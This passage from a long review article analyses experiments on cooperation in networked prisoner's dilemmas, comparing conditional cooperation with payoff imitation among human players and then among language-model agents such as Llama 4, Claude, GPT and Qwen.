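1. The player divides its earnings by its number of neighbours and subtracts the aspiration, here 0.5.
2. If the result is positive, the player adjusts the numbers behind its last choice so that it becomes more likely to choose the same again. If it is negative, the player adjusts them the other way.
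3. The size of the adjustment grows with the size of the surprise and with the player's learning rate.

With these payoffs, a cooperator with a share x of cooperating neighbours earns 1.5x − 0.5 per neighbour, and a defector earns 1.5x. Cooperating is therefore satisfying only if more than two thirds of the neighbours cooperate, while defecting is satisfying if more than one third do. Among cooperators, both those who have cooperated and those who have defected have a reason to repeat their choice, which is the moody pattern, including its tendency towards exploitation.

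It also helps explain why cooperation settled at about 30% on every network. When more than a third of the population cooperates, defectors are content and defect more. When fewer do, defectors are disappointed and some try cooperating again.

Cimini and Sánchez found that the three numbers settled around the same values from every starting distribution they tried, and that those values were compatible with the lines from the experiments. They call the behaviour evolutionarily stable in this sense. Adding players who always defect didn't change what the others learned, but it lowered cooperation to 25% when the added players made up a fifth of the population and to 20% when they made up two fifths.

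The result depended on the payoff players aspired to. When they wanted more than mutual cooperation pays, they alternated between cooperating and defecting, and cooperation rose to about 50%. When they were satisfied with less than mutual defection pays, cooperation could survive on fixed networks but not in a well-mixed population, contrary to the experiments. When aspirations adjusted to recent earnings, they stayed between those two payoffs and cooperation settled at about 20%.

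Cimini and Sánchez assume that players respond in the moody way from the outset, so their simulations show which kind of learning preserves the pattern, but not where it comes from. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) drop that assumption in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*. Their simulated players cannot see what others do and learn how often to cooperate only from their own earnings, yet as a group they show conditional cooperation and its moody variant. People on a network could therefore seem to react to their neighbours' moves when they are reacting to their own earnings. The two are hard to tell apart in the Spanish experiments, because a player's earnings depend directly on how many neighbours cooperated.

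Even if people learn in this way, the network may still affect cooperation in some games. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* argues that most experiments with low cooperation did not meet the condition b/c > k, where b/c is the benefit-to-cost ratio and k is the number of neighbours, and that later experiments that met it found more cooperation. *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity* (Ezaki and Masuda, 2017) reports that reinforcement learning approximately reproduces both outcomes, depending on b/c and k.

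## Showing or hiding the neighbours' earnings

The Spanish experiments favour conditional cooperation, but conditional cooperators and payoff imitators often make the same moves, so we can rarely tell from people's choices alone which rule they follow. Suppose Ada, on the four-neighbour grid, earns 30 cents when she and a neighbour both cooperate, 40 when only she defects, 10 when both defect and nothing when only the neighbour defects. This is a giving game in which a cooperator gives up 10 cents so that a neighbour gains 30, and everyone gets an extra 10 cents per game.

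Ada cooperates and earns 30 cents for each cooperating neighbour. If two of her four neighbours defect, she earns 60 cents, while each of those two earns at least 70 because she cooperates with them. She falls further behind if more neighbours defect. Conditional cooperation gives her a reason to defect, and so does payoff imitation, unless a cooperating neighbour earned even more than the defectors.

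If Ada defects and at least two of her neighbours cooperate, she earns at least 100 cents. Each cooperating neighbour earns at most 90, because Ada defects against them. An imitator in her position would therefore keep defecting, however many of her other neighbours cooperate. Moody conditional cooperators do much the same after defecting.

The two rules lead to different behaviour when neighbours make the same moves but earn different amounts. If Ada cooperates, a defector next to her could earn from 70 cents to 1.60 euros, depending on its other neighbours. An imitator is more likely to copy a defector who earns more, while a conditional cooperator treats all defectors alike. Researchers can look for this difference in records of past games, or hide the earnings and see whether people behave differently.

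### 400 students in Germany

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) used these payoffs. The 400 biology students played in 25 groups of 16, each on a 4-by-4 grid whose opposite edges connect. In 15 groups the players kept the same four neighbours for 25 rounds, and in the other 10 they moved to new positions after every round. Everyone saw the moves and earnings of the neighbours they had just played.

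Among players with fixed neighbours, 62% of early choices matched imitate-the-best. The share that did not match shrank by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% at the end. Players were also more likely to switch when the best-paid neighbour who had made the opposite move out-earned them by more, much as the Fermi rule predicts.

People often switched strategy even when they had no neighbour to copy. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated defected 28% of the time (only 45 cases), and defectors whose four neighbours all defected cooperated 25% of the time (1,400 cases). Traulsen and colleagues treat these switches as random exploration, like mutations in biology, and argue that they break up clusters of cooperators. Cooperation began at about 70% and fell at the same pace whether neighbours were fixed or changing. It declined in the same way among simulated players who copied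 their best-paid neighbour but often chose at random.

Two years later, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the choices of the same 400 students. About 75% of all choices matched the move of the best-paid player nearby. But that move was nearly always defection, so players who defected for other reasons also looked like imitators, and the share of matches was almost identical to the share of defections. The researchers also rearranged the players' positions 10,000 times and found slightly more matches in the real groups than in the rearranged ones. The difference was small but, unlike in the Madrid experiment, statistically significant.

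They also found the moody pattern both when neighbours stayed the same and when they changed. Retaliation against particular neighbours cannot explain it in the second case, because those players were about to meet different people whose last moves they could not see. In Madrid, cooperators' response had reversed when neighbours changed, but those players had already spent 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, while the German groups with changing neighbours were new to the game.

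The researchers fitted three rules to the data (imitate-the-best with exploration, the Fermi rule with exploration, and moody conditional cooperation) and simulated them on larger grids. Fixed neighbours made no difference to cooperation under any of the three. They increased cooperation only when the simulated players imitated the best and never explored.

### Payoff curves without payoff imitation

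The rising chance of switching remained the best evidence for payoff imitation. In *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014) looked for it in three experiments, with 240 German students who had fixed neighbours, 169 players in Madrid and 625 players on the larger Spanish lattice. The chance of switching followed the Fermi curve well only in the German data.

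They then sorted the German choices by the number of cooperating neighbours, from none to four. Within each group, the chance of switching no longer depended on the gap in earnings, and nearly all the values were within the range that arises when players' positions are rearranged at random. Cooperators still switched more often than defectors. Since cooperators usually earn less than their defecting neighbours and defectors usually earn more than their cooperating ones, pooling cooperators and defectors makes the chance of switching appear to rise with the gap.

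To check this explanation, Grujić and colleagues simulated moody conditional cooperators who ignored earnings, using the responses measured in each experiment. These simulated players switched more often as the payoff gap grew, much as people had. Simulated players who followed the Fermi rule, however, did not show the moody pattern. Conditional cooperation can therefore account for both patterns in the German data, while pairwise comparison of payoffs can account for only one. The tests for imitate-the-best were also negative, since players in all three experiments matched their best-paid neighbour about as often as the rearranged players did.

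This is strong evidence against payoff imitation as the main rule, but it does not exclude a small effect of earnings. Some groups are small once the choices are sorted, such as the 45 cooperators surrounded by cooperators, so the analysis could miss a modest effect. The researchers also could not know which neighbour a player had in mind, so they used the best-paid one who had made the opposite move. They concede that their analysis cannot definitely rule out imitate-the-best.

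### 80 players who saw earnings and 64 who did not

Hiding the earnings is a more direct test. In a 2007 experiment, Kirchkamp and Nagel showed some players what each neighbour earned, and others only the average earnings of the cooperators and defectors around them. The two groups behaved alike, but both could still see which move paid more. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020), Grujić and Lenaerts gave some players no information about their neighbours' earnings.

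The experiment involved 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, in nine sessions of 16. Participants played 50 rounds on a 4-by-4 grid with connected edges, so each had four neighbours. They did not know how many rounds there would be. In each game, two cooperators earned 5 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 6 and the cooperator 0. Everyone saw their neighbours' last moves and their own earnings. In five sessions (80 people), participants also saw each neighbour's total for the round, and in the other four (64 people) they did not.

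Players who didn't see their neighbours' totals could still work out part of the gap between their own earnings and their neighbours'. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 5 points and can infer that each defecting neighbour earned at least 9. A defecting neighbour may have earned as much as 24, though, and only players who saw the totals would know the actual amount.

Cooperation started at about 50% in both conditions and dropped to around 30% after about ten rounds. Neither the spread of cooperation across players (p = 0.60) nor the spread of earnings (p = 0.13) differed significantly between conditions. However, a regression on the individual choices found less cooperation when earnings were visible, with estimated levels halfway through the game of about 33% when they were visible and 40% when they were hidden.

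The clearer difference was in who switched. Grujić and Lenaerts estimated the chance that a player changes moves from d, the neighbours' lead in earnings over that player. Their coefficients give log-odds of

- −0.88 + 0.026d when earnings were hidden, and
- −0.89 + 0.064d when they were visible.

The table converts these into probabilities, taking d in points.

| Neighbours' lead over the player | Chance of switching, earnings hidden | Chance of switching, earnings visible |
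|---|---|---|
| −10 | 24% | 18% |
| 0 | 29% | 29% |
| 10 | 35% | 44% |
| 15 | 38% | 52% |

Seeing the neighbours' earnings hardly mattered when the gaps in earnings were small. When the gaps were large, cooperators who saw a defector earning much more were more likely to defect, and defectors who saw that they were well ahead were more likely to keep defecting.

People who could not see the earnings also switched more often as the gap widened. Because they never saw the totals, this part of the effect must come from something correlated with the gap, such as the neighbours' moves or the player's own. It accounts for about two fifths of the slope in the visible condition (0.026 out of 0.064). Without the hidden condition, the whole slope would have looked like payoff imitation.

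Both groups also showed the moody pattern. In another regression, having just cooperated raised a player's chance of cooperating by 35 percentage points, while each cooperating neighbour raised it by less than 3 points. Showing neighbours' earnings lowered the chance by about 4 points. One more defecting neighbour therefore made little difference, and no number of defecting neighbours reliably led a cooperator to defect.

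Grujić and Lenaerts conclude that people imitate more successful neighbours, and that a rule comparing payoffs, such as the Fermi rule, describes their behaviour better. But they cannot claim that every participant chose this way. A large gap in payoffs might provoke a stronger emotional reaction, without any reasoned decision to copy the winner. They think it unlikely that people learned faster in one condition, because cooperation followed the same course in both.

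The reported errors understate the uncertainty, because the regressions treat about 7,000 choices as independent even though each person made 50 of them and people in the same session influenced one another. There were only nine sessions. The estimate of switching also combines cooperators and defectors, who switch at different rates for reasons unrelated to earnings.

The 2014 comparison and the 2020 experiment are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. People respond mainly to their own and their neighbours' moves, and a conspicuous gap in earnings probably makes them somewhat more likely to defect. This fits van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing's finding that groups who attended to success cooperated less. It does not support the idea that imitation sustains cooperation on a network, since showing earnings, if anything, reduced cooperation.

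### Benefits larger than the number of neighbours

In one experiment, Rand, Nowak and colleagues did find that a fixed network sustains human cooperation (*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, 2014). They tested the condition b/c > k, which applies to death–birth copying but, as Wang and colleagues point out, not to players who compare payoffs with one neighbour.

Rand and colleagues placed people on a ring, linked to one, two or three players on each side. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60. After each round, players saw their neighbours' moves and earnings. In the first experiment, 109 Yale students played 50 rounds with two neighbours and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their positions but declined when they changed positions every round.

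The second experiment tested every combination of b/c and k from 2, 4 and 6, with 1,163 online participants playing 15 rounds. Where b/c exceeded k, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game. Elsewhere it kept falling, and it was no higher at b/c = k than at b/c < k. The three combinations with b/c > k also produced clusters of cooperators, and defectors there no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. The difference between these combinations and the others remained after the researchers controlled for b/c itself, so a high ratio alone does not explain it. When they reshuffled the players in these three combinations, cooperation declined.

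Exploration also depended on the game. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected 14.1% of the time when b/c was at most k, and 5.1% of the time when b/c was greater than k. Both rates are well below the 28% in the German experiment, where Rand and colleagues suggest the students rightly judged the game unfavourable to cooperation.

Most earlier experiments had not met the condition. For a prisoner's dilemma that is not a giving game, the equivalent of b/c is

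(T + R − P − S) / (T + P − R − S).

The ratio of the benefit of cooperation to its cost was 3 in the German experiment, where players had four neighbours, and 5.67 in Madrid, where they had eight. It was also 5.67 on the larger Spanish lattice, where players had only four neighbours, yet cooperation fell there too. Rand and colleagues reply that the researchers ran that network only once, and that the school-age players may have experimented more than adults would.

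Grujić and Lenaerts chose payoffs that met the condition b/c > k, with a b/c ratio of 5 and four neighbours. They expected 45 to 60% cooperation but observed 30 to 40%, and defectors earned significantly more than cooperators whether or not players could see their neighbours' earnings. They suggest that the condition may need revising, perhaps to require a wider margin between b/c and k.

However, b/c > k is an approximation for large populations, and the Brussels grids had 16 players. The exact threshold in the formula of Wang and colleagues, k(N − 2)/(N − 2k), is 7 for those grids, so the theory predicts the low cooperation seen there at a ratio of 5. Rand's online sessions averaged 24 players, which puts the threshold at 5.5 for four neighbours and 2.2 for two. All three successful combinations exceed their thresholds, though one only narrowly (6 against 5.5). The larger Spanish lattice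 is the exception, because with 625 players its threshold is about 4.04.

Meeting the condition does not prove that people copy successful neighbours either. Rand and colleagues note that conditional cooperators could produce the same result if they cooperate whenever that earns them more than universal defection would. A cooperator with x cooperating neighbours earns bx − ck. When b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour makes this positive, so the player defects only if all k neighbours do. In the threshold rule, θ then equals k, and two neighbouring cooperators would never switch to defection.

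If players followed this rule strictly, though, cooperation would last in more cases than it did in the experiment. With b/c = 4 and k = 4, a cooperator needs two cooperating neighbours to gain more than cooperating costs. Three cooperators in a row on the ring each have two, so they would cooperate for good. The same holds for b/c = 4 or 6 with k = 6. Yet cooperation at b/c = k was no higher than at lower ratios, so either the players did not follow this rule strictly or their spontaneous switches broke up the clusters.

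Every player on Rand's ring saw the neighbours' earnings, so the experiment cannot show whether the result required that information. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025) adapted the ring design for language models and found that the result did not carry over.

### Conditional cooperators who respond to the stakes

People's willingness to cooperate conditionally also depends on the payoffs of the game. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) had 138 online participants play eight two-player games in which one player moves first and the other responds. The participants stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, and learned no results until the end.

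Only 26% of people gave the same responses in all eight games, half of them always defecting and half always returning cooperation. People were less likely to return cooperation when they gained more by defecting, and more likely to do so when defecting would reduce the first player's earnings more.

So a person may defect after one neighbour's defection in one game and tolerate three in another, without looking at what any neighbour earned. Either rule could produce more cooperation at a higher b/c. These games had two players and no network, so they do not explain why the number of neighbours mattered on Rand's ring. But a cooperator there paid for every neighbour, so cooperating cost more as k rose, and conditional cooperators may have responded to that.

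Players may also learn from their own earnings, as in the reinforcement-learning models. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) combines this with imitation. Its simulated players sometimes copy neighbours by the death–birth rule. At other times they try the opposite move for a while and keep it if it earns them more than the old one did. A longer trial favours cooperation, because neighbours have time to copy the player who has started to cooperate.

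In the model, as on Rand's ring, spontaneous switches from cooperation to defection are more common when b/c is at most k. Cooperators respond to their neighbours more strongly than defectors do, although no player follows a conditional rule. Players' own earnings also influence their next move more than their neighbours' earnings do, as Kirchkamp and Nagel found with people. Hou and colleagues compare only these general patterns and do not fit the model to individual choices, so their results show that people could be mixing learning and copying, not that they are. They also set out to explain the lack of stable cooperation in the German experiment, which they mistakenly describe as meeting b/c > k. Its ratio was 3 with four neighbours, so the result needs no special explanation.

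Zhou and colleagues recommend experiments that control what players can see or record what they ask to see. None of the experiments discussed here has used the second method. If players had to click on a neighbour to see that neighbour's earnings, researchers would know whose earnings each player had looked at before switching, and could exclude switches made without looking at any.

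## Language models in the place of the human players

Researchers can also run these games with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In each round, software gives every player a prompt with the rules and its neighbours' last moves, and the model replies with its choice. Researchers can fill a network with hundreds of copies of one model, or delete a line from the prompt to find out whether it affects the players' choices. Most of these studies test whether models could stand in for people. They also show how AI agents respond to defectors, which varies a great deal between models.

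### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a ring

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports experiments from 2024 with two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The prompts asked each model to pretend to be a human in the ring experiment of Rand and colleagues, and showed it its neighbours' moves and points. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the benefit-to-cost ratio and the number of neighbours, and its cooperation rose and fell in a two-round cycle that people do not show. With two neighbours and a ratio of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when it met new partners every round than when it kept the same neighbours, whereas people had cooperated more with the same neighbours.

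The same researchers came close to measuring a switching threshold. They surrounded a single model with four cooperators for five rounds, then replaced one, two or three of them with defectors. Claude and GPT-4 cooperated less after one replacement and almost never after three. In their summary, however, the researchers write that all the models drifted towards random choices, and that GPT-4 and Mixtral were the ones that defected more as the number of defectors rose. The test gives no usable value of θ because the two descriptions conflict and each condition had only ten runs.

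### Nine models on the Spanish lattice

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, reran an experiment on 1,229 Spanish students with language models as the players, using the same payoffs, networks and sequence of changing neighbours. They called the two moves green and brown in the prompt to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. They also told each agent to maximise its own earnings and described its neighbours as humans, which they say affected behaviour substantially. After the first round, each agent saw its neighbours' last moves and earnings, with the earnings scaled to its own number of neighbours, as on the students' screens.

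The researchers first tried nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on the 625-player lattice. Cooperation varied widely between models and was highest with Qwen3 32B. To see whether changes to a model's alignment training matter, they included modified versions of Llama 3.1, which also behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the students' average, so they used it for the remaining experiments. Its resemblance to people is therefore partly a result of selection, and we should not expect it of language models in general.

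Cooperation among Llama 4 players fell early and then levelled off, as it had among the students. On the lattice, the two groups' cooperation rates in a given round typically differed by about 10 percentage points. The table compares average cooperation and the standard deviation, in percentage points, of individual players' cooperation rates.

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
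|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Hubs, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Hubs, changing neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

The fixed lattice had 625 copies of the same model, and the differences in how often they cooperated were close to what chance would produce. If every copy had cooperated with a probability of 29.1% in each of the 51 rounds, the spread in their cooperation rates would have been about 6.4 points, close to the 6.9 that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found. The students' spread was two and a half times what chance would produce, because some of them nearly always defected and others cooperated often.

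### The response to neighbours

Groups with similar average cooperation rates can follow different rules, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also measured how often agents cooperated given the share of cooperating neighbours and their own previous move. The table shows the typical gap (root mean square error), in percentage points, between Llama 4's and the students' probabilities of cooperating in the same situation.

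| Fixed network | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, all Llama 4 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| Lattice, 20% random players | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| Hubs, all Llama 4 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| Hubs, 20% random players | 23.2 | 16.1 |

On the lattice, students who had just cooperated did so again 46% to 58% of the time, depending on their neighbours. Llama 4 missed those figures by about 40 percentage points, more than three times the 12-point difference that neighbours made.

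Llama 4's likelihood of cooperating usually changed more with the number of cooperating neighbours than the students' did, and the relationship was not linear. After defecting on the lattice, students were somewhat less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, whereas Llama 4 was more likely to.

The agents' own last moves also affected their next moves less than the students' had. Llama 4 repeated its last move in 57.9% of rounds on the lattice, close to the 58.7% expected if an agent that cooperates 29.1% of the time chose each move independently of the last. The students repeated their moves 64.0% of the time, compared with an expected 53.5%. Students who nearly always defected account for some of that excess, but the moody pattern requires a player's last move to influence the next, and Llama 4 showed no such effect on average.

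Averaging helps explain why the network made no difference to people, but it may not apply to Llama 4, because the model's response was not linear. Llama 4 still cooperated about equally on both networks when its neighbours were fixed. When its neighbours changed, it cooperated 12 points more on the network with hubs, four times the students' gap.

### Adding players who choose at random

Some students may have played without any strategy, so Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random. On the lattice, both errors shrank, especially the one after cooperating. The round-to-round ups and downs also matched the students' better, with the correlation rising from 0.28 to 0.47. But the typical error in the overall level of cooperation grew slightly, from 9.8 to 10.9 points, and the slope after defecting was still reversed.

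The results do not show that people behave like a mix of 80% Llama 4 agents and 20% random players. The error after cooperating kept falling as the researchers added random agents, down to 3.5 points when random players made up 90% of the population. Random players cooperate half the time whatever their neighbours do, and the students' probability after cooperating also happened to be near one half, so a population made up entirely of random players would differ from the students' line by only about 5 points. After defecting, students cooperated much less than half the time, and the error was smallest at 70% random players and then grew. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues say that the random players do not correct the model, because the mismatch in how agents respond to neighbours remains.

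### One defecting model among four cooperative ones

In the lattice experiment every agent was a copy of one model, but agents that meet in practice may run on different ones. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, mixed six models in groups of five. Each player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player got back 0.32 of each token it contributed. The researchers counted a player as cooperating in any round in which it contributed anything.

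The researchers first tested groups of five copies of one model that could not communicate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 100% of rounds, GPT-4o in 99.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, DeepSeek V3 in 64%, Grok 3 in 16% and Qwen Plus in none, so they classed Grok and Qwen as defectors. These rates are not very stable, though. In another batch with the same conditions, Gemini cooperated in 55.5% of rounds and DeepSeek in 97%.

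In the mixed groups, players could send public and private messages. When the groups elected a manager who could fine or reward members, every mix cooperated in 99% to 100% of rounds. The table shows the results without a manager, from two games of 20 rounds per mix.

| Group of five | Models classed as defectors | Rounds with a contribution | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude, one Qwen | Qwen | 99.5% | 19.5 |
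| All six models except Qwen | Grok | 99.5% | 18.2 |
| All except Grok | Qwen | 85.5% | 17.1 |
| All except Gemini | Qwen, Grok | 90.0% | 12.5 |
| All except DeepSeek | Qwen, Grok | 86.5% | 12.9 |
| All except GPT-4o | Qwen, Grok | 84.0% | 16.8 |
| All except Claude | Qwen, Grok | 80.5% | 12.9 |

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one defector but not two, unless someone enforces contributions. In every unmanaged group that included both Qwen and Grok, the two models' contributions fell towards zero by round 20. Four copies of Claude kept a single Qwen contributing throughout. But the third row of the table doesn't fit the conclusion, because Qwen was the only defector there too and the group did no better than some groups with two. The outcome seems to depend on what the other four models do as well as on the number of defectors.

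These results show whether cooperators can convert a defector, so we can't infer from them a switching threshold of two, meaning that two defectors are enough to convert a cooperator. In the group with four copies of Claude, Qwen didn't defect in any lasting way. Even if every Claude agent always gave the full 20 tokens, Qwen must have given at least 17 on average for the group average to reach 19.5. The Claude agents therefore never faced a neighbour who kept defecting, and we do not know how they would have responded to one.

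The mixes with two defectors don't establish a threshold either. Qwen and Grok made 80 of the 200 choices in each mix. Players gave nothing 39 times in the worst mix and 20 times in the best, so those two models could account for every zero even if no cooperator ever switched to defecting. Cooperators may still have given less, but the measure counts only contributions of zero. The rules let only a manager see individual contributions. If that was also true in groups without a manager, an agent could learn who had defected only from messages or by guessing from the total.

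The messages probably explain part of the result with Claude. All-Qwen groups contributed nothing without messages but contributed in 62% of rounds with them, and all-Grok groups with messages contributed in 95%. The fair baseline for Qwen among four copies of Claude is therefore 62%, not zero.

### Whether agents respond to their partners at all

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured how language models respond to a single defection in a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. They compared how likely a model was to cooperate after both players had cooperated with how likely it was after it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Three small reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after the partner's defection. Two ordinary chat models were 7 points more likely to cooperate on average,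 and one of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was 28 points more likely.

In larger groups, models may respond to partners in ways that fit neither payoff imitation nor conditional cooperation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game in which six players hold 40 units each and give 0, 2 or 4 of them to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, which is an equal share of 2 units per player per round, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a set probability. They placed one model beside five scripted partners and varied the partners' behaviour and the probability of catastrophe. All players could see what each of the others had given.

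For four of the five models, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with the partners explained at most 5%. The agents were therefore responding to their partners. The table shows how much each gave before the outcome was settled, usually after about six rounds, when the pool had either reached the target or could no longer reach it.

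| Model | Beside five who always gave nothing | Beside five who always gave 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 |

Only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more to generous partners, as a conditional cooperator would. The other four models gave more when their partners gave nothing. Gemini contributed about 2 units per round even though all five of its partners defected every time, and it stopped once the target was out of reach. This behaviour doesn't fit a rule of defecting once a set number of partners, from one to five, have defected. Qwen and Grok kept giving even after the target was out of reach, when their contributions could no longer help anyone.

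The rules of this game may encourage such responses, because a player can have good reason to make up for others' shortfall if the group might still reach the target. Giving more to defectors never has this benefit in the prisoner's dilemma. The results show that models can respond to their partners without following conditional cooperation, but not how the same models would play on a lattice.

Huynh and colleagues also found that one agent in a mixed group could make the group miss its target without turning any other agent into a defector. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Each Gemini agent gave exactly its share, which left nothing extra to cover a shortfall, and Qwen usually gave nothing in the final round, when the others could no longer respond.

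### What agents know about the neighbourhood

Experiments that remove part of the prompt come closer to showing what an agent's choice depends on. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) gave 50 copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, different personality descriptions and let each agent choose a separate move for every neighbour. When Qiu removed information about the neighbourhood's behaviour in the last round, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25% across the networks. Removing the record of earlier rounds between two players hardly changed the average. The agents thus seem to have relied more on their neighbours' general behaviour than on how a particular partner had treated them. Still, a lower average doesn't show how an agent's choice changes with each additional defector.

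Qiu also compared two networks. Averaged over a 20-round game, both players cooperated on 48% of the links in a regular network where everyone had four neighbours, but on only 37% when half the links led to random players. Qiu argues that clustering in the regular network protects cooperators and that shortcuts let exploiters in. But Qiu measured more clustering in the network with shortcuts (0.14) than in the regular one (0.09), so clustering can't explain the difference.

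In a network with hubs, changing the personalities of the five best-connected agents had a large effect on cooperation. Both players cooperated on 67.5% of links when these hubs were warm and sociable, 28% when they were commanding and goal-driven, and 43.8% when personalities were random. Some of this effect is direct, because hubs take part in many of the links and their partners could see their personality type. The difference therefore doesn't show how far cooperation or defection spread beyond the hubs' neighbours.

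### Rules inferred from choices

All these studies infer a rule from the moves that models made. Grujić and Lenaerts compared people who saw their neighbours' earnings with people who did not, but none of these studies made that comparison with models. On the Spanish lattice, Llama 4 received both moves and earnings, and agents who copied successful neighbours could produce some of the same response curves as agents who counted cooperators. Running the comparison would only require leaving the earnings out of the prompt.

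Asking the models for their rule is not a reliable way to find it, because a model's stated reasoning may differ from what drives its play. Huynh and colleagues asked models in separate calls whether giving an equal share or giving nothing paid more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk.

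### Copying the model that earns most

Payoff imitation can occur among language models even when no agent copies another, if the people who deploy them replace models that earn little with models that earn more. Huynh and colleagues simulated this with the payoffs from their mixed groups. An agent compared its earnings with those of another random agent and switched to that agent's model with a probability given by the Fermi rule (noise K = 1).

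The outcome depended on the size of the population. In a population of one group of six, selection favoured Qwen, which tended to give less than the others in its group. Within a group, whoever gives less always earns more, unless a catastrophe is certain and leaves everyone with nothing. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, against 76% for randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 whose groups formed at random, selection favoured Gemini's equal-share play at moderate and high risk, and this change appeared with as few as seven or eight agents. At low risk, selection favoured Qwen at both population sizes. These results held under stronger selection but not under weak selection, and they changed when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.
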